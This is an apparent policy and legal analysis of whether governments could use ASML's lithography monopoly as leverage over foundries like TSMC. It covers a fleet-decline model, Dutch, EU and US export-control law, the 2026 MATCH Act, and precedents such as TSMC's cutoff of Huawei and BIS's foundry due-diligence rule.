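Service withdrawal has been tested on a large scale once, though not with EUV machines. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and had paused support for machines already in its fab. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Its 2025 report still lists US limits on support for advanced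 Chinese fabs among the risks to its business.

The Chinese companies kept producing chips. TechInsights found a newer generation of YMTC's memory on sale in early 2025. SMIC later developed N+3, which requires more from its DUV scanners than any of its earlier processes. SMIC could not have done this if losing American engineers had stopped its machines within months.

The withdrawal was only partial. ASML could still send non-American engineers, and it went on selling and servicing many DUV machines in China. Chinese customers accounted for 36.1 percent of its sales in 2024 and 29.1 percent in 2025. Some of that buying looks like stockpiling ahead of tighter rules, but it could also be normal demand. ASML attributes its Chinese sales mainly to ordinary chips, and China has been building many factories to make them.

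Chinese fabs also found parts elsewhere. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that they were improving older ASML scanners with second-hand components. The fabs kept producing, but it is much less clear how much output they lost or how many machines they stripped to keep others going.

TSMC would find it harder to replace EUV support in several ways:

- DUV scanners have no tin plasma, and their light sources need no collector facing a spray of metal. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, also makes DUV light sources, so ASML's Cymer business has a competitor.
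- ASML has thousands of machines in use, most of them DUV, and owners often sell old ones. There are only a few hundred EUV scanners, nearly all in the hands of a few companies that want to keep them.
- Etching machines have several makers, including Chinese ones. An engineer who understands a competitor's etching machine already knows much of what it takes to repair another. Nobody outside ASML and its customers has that kind of experience with EUV in volume production.

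But TSMC has more experience with EUV than SMIC had with some of the machines it had to maintain itself. TSMC also has more machines to take parts from, and it can pay suppliers well if they are allowed to sell.

### How quickly a fleet might decline

A simple example shows how stocks, breakdowns and salvaged parts combine. Suppose a foundry has 100 EUV scanners and ASML's support ends completely. These are illustrative assumptions, since ASML doesn't publish the failure rates needed for a forecast:

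- The foundry has enough spare parts to keep all 100 machines running for six months.
- After that, 6 percent of the working machines break down each month because of a part the foundry can't replace.
- For every two machines that break down, the foundry strips one for parts and uses them to repair the other. The fleet therefore shrinks by 3 percent a month.

After the first six months, the number of working scanners at month t is:

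working scanners = 100 × 0.97^(t − 6)

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares total output over the two years with that of 100 scanners running normally.

| Assumptions | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Two-year output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 100 | 83 | 69 | 58 | 82% |
| No spare parts in stock | 83 | 69 | 58 | 48 | 70% |
| 12 months of spare parts | 100 | 100 | 83 | 69 | 91% |
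| 2% break down each month | 100 | 94 | 89 | 83 | 93% |
| 20% break down each month | 100 | 53 | 28 | 15 | 57% |
| No repairs with stripped parts | 100 | 69 | 48 | 33 | 69% |

In the starting case, the foundry loses nothing for six months and still has more than half its scanners after two years. Doubling the stock of parts delays the decline by another six months. The failure rate makes the biggest difference and is the hardest number for an outsider to estimate. At 2 percent a month, the foundry could wait out a long dispute, while at 20 percent it would lose nearly half its machines within six months of running out of parts.

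Stripping machines for parts helps only if they fail for different reasons. A foundry can take the droplet generator from a scanner with a broken laser and put it in one whose laser works. But if every machine needs a new collector, the collectors in the stripped machines are worn out too. In that kind of shortage, the table's last row is more realistic than its first.

The example leaves out some losses. Scanners would slow down as their collectors got dirtier, even before they failed, and calibration problems would reduce the share of good chips. It also leaves out the foundry's ability to choose which chips to cut. TSMC prints phone and computer processors on EUV machines as well as AI chips. If it lost 18 percent of its EUV output, it could protect its most profitable customers and make fewer chips for the others, so AI chip production might fall by much less than 18 percent, or not at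 all.

A foundry's shrinking fleet would also fall short of the one it had planned. The world's EUV fleet is growing by roughly a fifth in 2026. If this foundry had expected its 100 scanners to grow by 20 percent a year, it would have had 144 after two years. In the starting case it has 58, a gap of 86, because 44 machines never arrived and 42 broke down. If ASML stopped only new deliveries, the gap would be about half as large, and the foundry's existing 100 scanners would keep printing chips.

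## Which governments can give ASML orders, and for what purposes

The Netherlands can stop ASML from shipping EUV machines and parts, and the United States claims the same power. Both have used these powers against China. They could lawfully use them in some ways to make TSMC accept rules about the chips it makes for its customers, though other ways would be of doubtful legality. Dutch law limits such use more tightly than US law does.

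### Dutch and EU export licences

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It contains a common list of controlled items, but national governments decide on licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government for licences to export machines from the Netherlands.

The list covers scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, so exporting an EUV machine to any country outside the EU requires authorisation. It also covers specially designed components and software. A replacement droplet generator therefore needs authorisation, but an ordinary cable does not.

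How closely the Dutch government looks at an export depends on where the fab is. A standing EU authorisation lets companies send most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan, without a separate application. It doesn't cover Taiwan or South Korea. Goods moving within the EU mostly need no licence. The Dutch government could therefore most easily attach conditions to supplies for TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea. For Intel's American fabs, it would first have to withdraw the standing authorisation from ASML. Its export licences don't apply to Intel's EUV fab in Ireland.

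Repairs are harder to control than machines. The EU list generally exempts the minimum technology and software needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item that a government has already authorised for export. The regulation has separate rules on technical assistance, but they mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo, neither of which describes repairing a TSMC scanner that prints phone and AI chips. An engineer who works for ASML's Taiwanese subsidiary and uses parts already in Taiwan may be outside Dutch jurisdiction. To stop that engineer, the Dutch government would probably need to adopt a new national measure or order the parent company to act. It has firmer control over new parts, without which wear would eventually shut down a fleet of scanners.

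Governments can also control items not on the EU list, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV scanners, and it extended the requirement to two older models in 2024. The Dutch government can also revoke licences it has already granted. In January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked one for DUV shipments to China. The government stopped EUV exports to China without formally refusing a licence, by letting ASML's existing one expire in 2019 and never renewing it.

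The Dutch government can also use laws other than export law to give a chip company orders. In September 2025 it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It suspended the order that November. But that law is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, so it would be an odd basis for telling ASML to withhold goods.

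### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States claims authority over ASML's products in several ways, and none of them requires the machine to pass through American territory.

One basis for US control over ASML's exports is the American content in its machines. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product generally falls under US export law if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For example, a $60 million scanner with $12 million of controlled American parts is at 20 percent, so the rule doesn't cover it. In October 2023 the United States lowered the threshold to zero for certain DUV scanners going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring one under US law unless the exporting country had equivalent controls.

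The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Each version of the rule also defines which buyers or destinations trigger it. Some versions extend to products that merely contain a chip made this way. Since almost every chip factory uses American tools or software, and a scanner contains many chips, these versions can cover nearly any scanner.

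The US can also regulate Americans abroad, and its October 2022 restriction on supporting advanced Chinese fabs applies to them wherever they work. But the underlying law ties this power to particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services, so extending it to ordinary repairs at TSMC would require a creative interpretation.

The most practical way for the United States to give ASML orders is through components, especially the EUV light sources from San Diego. It can control exports of those light sources and forbid their use in machines for particular customers, without having to claim authority over Dutch-made goods. ASML can dispute whether US law covers a finished scanner, but it can't build one without the light source.

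Until now, the US government has mostly claimed these powers without using them in full, exempting the Netherlands in return for Dutch export controls. When the Dutch government extended its DUV licensing in 2024, ASML began applying to it for exports that had previously required US permission.

### Conditions on the chips a foundry makes

Suppose the Dutch government told ASML that it could send parts to TSMC only if TSMC registered every AI chip it made. The condition would bind ASML, which holds the licence. TSMC would have to give an undertaking to register its chips, and if it broke this undertaking, the government could suspend the licence but would have no obvious power to fine TSMC. Export licences usually last up to two years, so officials could check TSMC's conduct each time ASML needed a renewal.

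EU law leaves room for some conditions on export licences. Governments deciding on a licence must consider their international commitments, foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk that the goods will be diverted to someone else. But diversion normally concerns the exported item, and TSMC's scanner stays in its fab. The chips it makes are new products that another company designed and sells.

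A government could answer that the end use of a scanner is to make chips, so what happens to the chips is relevant. The Dutch government reasoned partly this way in 2023, when it justified its DUV controls by the role of advanced chips in weapons. How far the reasoning stretches depends on the duty:

- Refusing orders from prohibited customers fits fairly well. The condition would keep a Dutch machine from making chips for a military that the Netherlands doesn't want to supply.
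- Reporting every AI chip to a registry fits less well, because most of the chips would go to lawful customers. The government would have to argue that it can't find the dangerous ones without counting them all.
- Refusing to make chips without location verification is the hardest to justify. The condition would change a product that an American company designs in California and sells mostly to other American companies, and the link to the use of the scanner is thin.

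Dutch administrative law forbids an authority from using a power for any purpose other than the one the legislature intended, and from causing harm out of proportion to its aim. ASML could challenge an order in court on either ground. World trade rules are another obstacle because they generally prohibit export restrictions, and their security exception is easier to use for military supplies or an international emergency than for a general policy on AI chips.

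The government's best reply is that "public security" is a broad term. In a 1995 case about an industrial furnace bound for Libya, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations could threaten a country's security. A government that could show a specific danger from untracked AI chips would have a respectable case. An international agreement to track AI chips would help even more, because licensing officials would have to take that commitment into account. Using ASML's monopoly to enforce a treaty would therefore be on firmer legal ground than using it to impose duties that one government created by itself.

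American law is more permissive. Congress allows export controls for foreign policy as well as national security, and the Commerce Department routinely attaches conditions to licences. Courts have little power to review the department's decisions, because the main export control statute exempts those decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies. The department could therefore write a condition on TSMC's customers relatively easily.

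It would also be largely unnecessary. TSMC relies on American equipment and software, so the United States can claim control over the chips themselves. It does so in a January 2025 rule, which presumes that advanced processors from a foundry are restricted AI chips unless an approved designer ordered them or someone can show that they fall below set limits. TSMC therefore has to know more about its customers, and ASML plays no part. Taiwan can regulate TSMC even more directly, under its own laws.

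Governments rarely publish the conditions of individual export licences, so outsiders can't tell whether an ASML licence has ever contained a condition about the chips a foundry makes for its customers. The first version of the MATCH Act, the US bill on equipment sales to China, is a public text that comes close to such a condition.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with members of both parties. Its purpose is to stop China from buying or maintaining chipmaking equipment that it can't yet produce itself. The bill also covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

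The bill would control any equipment for which these countries have no high-volume product comparable to the market leader's. The minimum list includes all immersion DUV scanners, which can be used for advanced chips, regardless of their precision. Existing controls are looser for less precise models.

The covered factories include fabs in China that make advanced chips and all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and China's two main memory makers. The bill also covers Chinese equipment makers, so that they can't use foreign parts to build replacements. But it exempts existing fabs in China whose owners are headquartered elsewhere. TSMC and Samsung, the companies that the ASML lever would target, would therefore keep their supplies for their fabs in Nanjing and Xi'an.

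Its definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice, in person or remotely. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who looked at the error log of a scanner in China and suggested a fix would be servicing that scanner.

The bill puts pressure on allies through a fixed sequence:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the covered machines and factories. They also start negotiating at once with allied countries that make such equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan.
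2. Within 150 days, they either certify that all these countries have adopted matching controls or name the ones that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
3. For equipment from the named countries, the United States imposes its own controls and denies licences for servicing at the covered factories.
4. If an ally later adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its own. If the ally then weakens them, the United States must reimpose its controls within 60 days.

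To make this possible, the bill would lower the threshold for US content to zero and cover products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Officials could instead restrict the use of essential American components, which for ASML are the light sources.

American export controls deny supply to Chinese fabs, which can't recover it by promising to behave differently. The United States is trying to compel the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments can avoid American controls on their companies by passing the controls Washington wants.

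The bill's definition of a covered factory goes further by including any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei, a phrase that isn't limited to China. If an allied country failed to match the controls, a fab in Taiwan that accepted an order from Huawei could lose its servicing. Read literally, the definition might also cover fabs that worked for Huawei in the past, as TSMC's did until 2020, though the sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that. The phrase makes a foundry's access to repairs depend on whose chips it makes, which is a limited form of using ASML as leverage over foundries. Its purpose is still to keep chips from a Chinese company, and it would impose no duty concerning other customers' chips.

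### From April to December 2026

Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, with co-sponsors including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The bill has the same 150 days and the same refusal to license servicing, but limits the servicing rule to factories in the countries concerned. It calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

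A week later, Baumgartner had a softer substitute for his bill ready, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It drops the phrase about manufacturing for Huawei and no longer names immersion DUV scanners, though it still covers lithography machines through categories on the US control list. In June he offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

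| Version | Time for allies | Possible extension | Exports of covered machines | Servicing at covered factories |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Denied | Licence required, denied |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | Denied | Licence required, denied |
| House substitute, 20 April | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Licence required |
| House defence amendment, 16 June | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Licence required |

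The change to servicing may be smaller than it looks. In both later texts, officials must certify each year that they review licence applications for servicing "under the same standard". If that phrase refers to the preceding clause, which sets a presumption of denial for exports, officials would still deny most applications to service covered factories. It could also mean only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. ASML's business in China depends a good deal on which interpretation applies.

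Supporters want the stricter version because they expect it to do damage. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". A complete ban would go well beyond the partial withdrawal of 2022. The estimate is plausible if the ban works, but a few years is slow for a government that wants a quick result.

By July, lawmakers were trying to add three export control measures to the defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Two of them are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

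Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important holdout on the chip measures. On 3 December, Politico reported that he had signalled support for them for the first time (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence package and could release it within days.

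As of 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise text. The MATCH Act was close to passage but not yet law, and its final wording on servicing was still open. A House version from April would only require a licence for servicing, but the final text could still follow the Senate bill, which would refuse such licences.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch government began lobbying months before the bill neared passage. In June, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described a second round of ministerial talks in Washington within a short period. In November, the government opposed the bill publicly, telling Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (reported in Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US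 MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the government's reasons as sovereignty and economic risk.

In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at stake at up to $9 billion. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). A day later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

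Dutch MPs then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress, and by 7 December Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

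The Dutch government has also taken its case to the EU, as DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* describes. The EU has two legal tools that could apply.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, allows it to retaliate when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to force a decision on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act fits that description unusually well, since it makes American controls depend on whether the Dutch government changes its policy. The EU could respond with tariffs or by restricting American services and American companies' access to public contracts. But it would need the support of a large majority of member states, and some may not want a trade conflict with Washington over ASML's sales to China.

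The other tool is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The EU has used it against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the statute's list, ASML could not comply with both EU and US law. Many European companies left Iran despite the statute because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML, which makes its light sources there, would be under even more pressure to comply with US law.

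### Whether Washington or The Hague has more leverage

Washington looks stronger in most respects. It can cut off essential components, penalise ASML's American operations and create difficulties for its American staff. The House substitute would also have the Commerce Department write directly to the heads of equipment makers in allied countries to explain their obligations and the penalties. Such a letter to ASML's chief executive would effectively be an order from a foreign government.

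The Netherlands has fewer ways than the United States to retaliate without hurting itself. Washington can harm ASML while leaving most American companies unharmed, at least for a while. If the Dutch government withheld EUV machines from Intel or from TSMC's fabs in Arizona, it would damage American plans to make more chips at home, but ASML would also lose sales and its American customers would be encouraged to fund a rival.

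The counterargument is that Washington has kept seeking Dutch consent for good reason. The existing restrictions on EUV and advanced DUV sales to China work largely through Dutch licences. Dutch officials can inspect a shipment before it leaves and question the company that made it. Without their help, the United States would have to find out from abroad which Dutch engineers had remotely advised which Chinese fab. If the United States cut off light sources to punish ASML, deliveries to American and Taiwanese fabs would stop too.

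Congress seems to recognise this. Even the strictest version of the bill starts with negotiations and rewards countries that adopt their own controls, and the later House texts give allies 90 more days. The Netherlands may therefore be able to get something in return for its consent, such as continued permission to service older machines, but this gives it less power than a veto would.

Washington could impose many obligations on TSMC directly, through its control over chips made with American technology, and would need ASML mainly as an extra threat. The Hague has no comparable hold on TSMC apart from ASML. If it acted alone in threatening TSMC's supply of ASML machines, it would endanger chips that American companies depend on and could expect an immediate reaction from Washington. The two governments could avoid conflicting orders by making the threat together, but they would first have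 to agree on what to demand. They are currently fighting over how to restrict China, even though they broadly share that goal.

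## When dependence on equipment has changed what foundries did

No government is reported to have threatened a foundry's supply from ASML to change how the foundry treats its customers. The nearest precedents are US export controls, which apply to foreign foundries because their fabs use American tools. The US government has used these controls to make TSMC drop Huawei, to make foundries vet the companies whose chips they make, and to decide each year what equipment foreign-owned fabs in China may receive. The foundries have nearly always complied, but TSMC still made a very large number of AI chips that ended up with Huawei.

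### TSMC drops Huawei

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because the chips had too little American content to fall under US law. Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue that year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, closed this gap on 15 May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule. Wilson Sonsini's *Expansion of US Export Controls on Huawei Designed or Produced Items* explains that a foundry now needed an American licence to ship chips made to Huawei's designs if a major component of its plant was made with listed US technology or software. Every leading-edge fab met this condition. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) warned that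 foundries outside the United States might have to stop supplying Huawei and affiliates such as its chip design business, HiSilicon.

A foundry that ignored the rule risked a fine of up to twice the value of the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. BIS can also bar a violator from receiving American goods. It did this to the Chinese phone maker ZTE in April 2018, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The same order against TSMC would have cut it off from American etching, deposition and inspection machines, and probably from EUV scanners too, because their light sources are American. BIS never had to threaten TSMC with this publicly.

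TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May. BIS allowed shipments of some chips already in production until 14 September (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products*, 2020). TSMC told investors in July that it didn't plan to ship anything to Huawei after that date.

TSMC could give up a customer that size fairly easily because other companies wanted the capacity, and its revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020. More than half of that revenue came from North American customers, so TSMC had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington apart from its need for equipment. The episode is good evidence that a foundry will drop a major customer when its access to American technology is at risk, but weaker evidence of what a foundry would do if complying were expensive.

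In August, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* listed more of Huawei's foreign affiliates, replaced a general licence with a narrower one and tightened the control on foreign-made chips. The May version had covered chips that Huawei designed, but Huawei could still buy standard phone chips from a company such as Taiwan's MediaTek. The August version also covered other companies' chips if the seller knew they were going to Huawei.

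TSMC knew which designs came from HiSilicon because HiSilicon sent them, but it had to rely largely on what other designers told it about where their chips would go.

Outsiders have checked TSMC's compliance mainly by buying Huawei products and taking them apart. In January 2024 TechInsights found a 5-nanometre TSMC chip in a new Huawei laptop. The chip had been packaged around the third quarter of 2020, so it probably came from stock that Huawei built up before the deadline rather than from a breach.

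### The Sophgo dies

Another teardown, in autumn 2024, produced a more serious finding. TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (a single piece of patterned silicon) made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

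TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List the following January.

By then TSMC had already made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design, most of which probably reached Huawei, according to a 2025 estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that government officials put the number at more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so the dies in Heim's estimate would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors before any packaging losses. Nobody has shown that TSMC knowingly sent Huawei any chips after September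 2020.

The dies were probably made without EUV. Reports usually describe them only as 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC first made with DUV alone. A later version of the process used EUV for a few layers, but Ahmad and Wagner say Huawei had been that version's only customer, so an order for it from a little-known Chinese designer should have attracted attention. A government that threatened only TSMC's EUV supply would therefore probably have targeted machines that weren't involved in the breach, although ASML also makes most of TSMC's DUV scanners.

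The penalty has taken longer than the new restrictions. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million of unlawful shipments. BIS normally begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and calculates the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. According to Tom's Hardware, BIS had taken no official action against TSMC at that point.

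BIS had not imposed a billion-dollar fine on TSMC by early 2026. That February, BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million against the American equipment maker Applied Materials and described it as the second-highest in its history. The highest was Seagate's $300 million fine in 2023 for selling hard disk drives to Huawei, so BIS could not have fined TSMC more than Applied Materials by then. It doesn't appear to have announced a settlement with TSMC since.

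The Seagate case also suggests that fines fall well short of the maximum. Seagate had shipped more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, so BIS could have fined it about $2.2 billion, but it settled for 14 percent of that. Even the full $1 billion fine would be about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue. The investigation, the lost Chinese business and the rules that followed have probably mattered more to TSMC than the prospect of a fine.

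### The January 2025 foundry rule

To help foundries spot disguised AI chips, BIS had already told them in 2023 to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a chip can exceed the US performance limits with fewer transistors, and a customer could order dies that are each below the threshold and have another company combine them later.

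According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and even with permission, the foundry can find it hard to work out the chip's performance from the file. BIS therefore chose two criteria that manufacturers can check more easily: the process used to make the chip, which the foundry knows, and the approximate number of transistors in the finished package.

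The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. It covers logic chips made on processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with transistors that aren't flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted processor for data centres, which needs a licence. As BIS first wrote the rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

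1. The chip comes from an approved or "authorized" designer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) notes that the designer must also provide a datasheet or other statement that the chip falls below the performance limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit.
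3. An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry doesn't have to count anything, because BIS defines the approximate count of each die as:

transistor count = die area × transistors the process can fit into each unit of area

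A designer therefore can't get under the limit by leaving part of a die empty. The table applies the formula at 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, the density Ahmad and Wagner give for TSMC's N6 process.

| Silicon in the package | Approximate transistors | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---:|---|
| One phone-sized die, 140 mm² | 15.1 billion | Yes |
| Two phone-sized dies, 280 mm² in total | 30.2 billion | No |
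| One large AI die, 800 mm² | 86.2 billion | No |

The second row shows why BIS cares who does the packaging. A foundry that ships bare dies of 140 square millimetres can't tell from the dies whether the customer will use them singly or package several together. On a denser process, smaller chips also exceed the limit. Even a single die of 140 square millimetres would exceed it at twice N6's density, which may be why BIS planned to raise the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

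These tests would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place. Sophgo wasn't an approved designer and couldn't have become one because it is based in China. A large AI die on a 7-nanometre process would almost certainly have exceeded the limit, whatever Sophgo told TSMC it was for.

#### Approved designers and quarterly reports

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, and its list of approved packaging companies had 24. Applicants must describe their ownership and record-keeping and agree to on-site reviews. BIS and other agencies then look at each applicant's compliance history, customers, suppliers and ability to prevent diversion.

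Authorized designers are companies that BIS hasn't vetted but that are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and have no Chinese parent. A foundry that makes restricted or presumptively restricted chips for an authorized designer must report to BIS every quarter. The report lists the designer, its contact person, a description of the chips and the quantity sold. It also includes a vetting form with questions about the customer's legitimacy, any matches with US screening lists, and warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer that seems to be overpaying.

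The duty BIS placed on foundries is the closest existing equivalent of a chip governance duty that requires a foundry to report on its products. BIS chose foundries because only a few can make these chips, while they deal with many more designers and packaging companies.

But the reports leave out most of the important AI chips, because a foundry no longer has to report on a designer once that designer is approved. All five chip designers in Belfield's proposed registry are on the approved list. The reports were meant to help BIS catch another company like Sophgo, so it made sense to concentrate on less familiar companies. A government that wanted to count the world's AI processors would need a broader reporting requirement, and even then a foundry could report only what it had shipped to designers and packagers.

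#### The rule in late 2026

The rule is still in force, although its status was confusing for a while. BIS had written parts of it to fit the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published the same month. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce that system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty this left about the provisions tied to it. Designers would also have had to apply for approval to keep their authorized status from April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December.

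Chinese designers, meanwhile, used the routes still open to them. Some still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2026, provided their chips passed the tests. In June, two US senators asked the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (*Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, Taipei Times, 2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and removes some of the ways to overcome the foundry presumption. Where a designer and its ultimate parent are based determines which ones it loses. For the Chinese customers affected, TSMC can no longer use a chip's technical characteristics to establish that it is unrestricted, and the customer needs a licence unless an exception applies.

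TSMC responded within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter, says the company ordered staff to halt affected work at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtained licences. It would generally offer them only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Those older processes normally fall outside the foundry presumption, so TSMC seems to be leaving a margin. Staff must also check customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders from subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

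Samsung suspended some shipments as well. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the affected customers were Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Some Chinese companies had been using independent packaging and testing firms to certify that their chips weren't restricted, and BIS had now limited that practice. Samsung didn't stop all production for the two companies, and the amount affected is unclear.

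So foundries are obeying the rule, though BIS is not publicly known to have punished one for breaking it. The rule's bluntness also hurts them, because even phone chips need licences if their Chinese designers can no longer show that the chips aren't for AI. An industry source told the *Financial Times* that Washington would probably grant those licences, but that the delays could seriously disrupt production.

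### Yearly approvals for fabs in China

Access to equipment was the bargaining chip in dealings with Asian chipmakers with factories in China. Samsung makes memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes it in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it let these factories keep receiving American tools. It later gave them Validated End-User status, which let suppliers ship approved items to them without applying for a licence each time.

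The status required a company to tell BIS who owned it, explain how it would keep records and certify that it would follow the programme's rules. The company could use the equipment only for approved civilian purposes at the listed sites, and it had to accept visits from US officials. IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* refers to "ongoing security commitments" without giving details. No public account suggests that, to keep their tools, the factories had to trace their chips or refuse particular buyers.

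In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from the Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China on 31 December, including the Dalian factory that SK Hynix had bought from Intel (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). TSMC said its Nanjing fab would lose its status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025) put the extra work at 1,000 licence applications.

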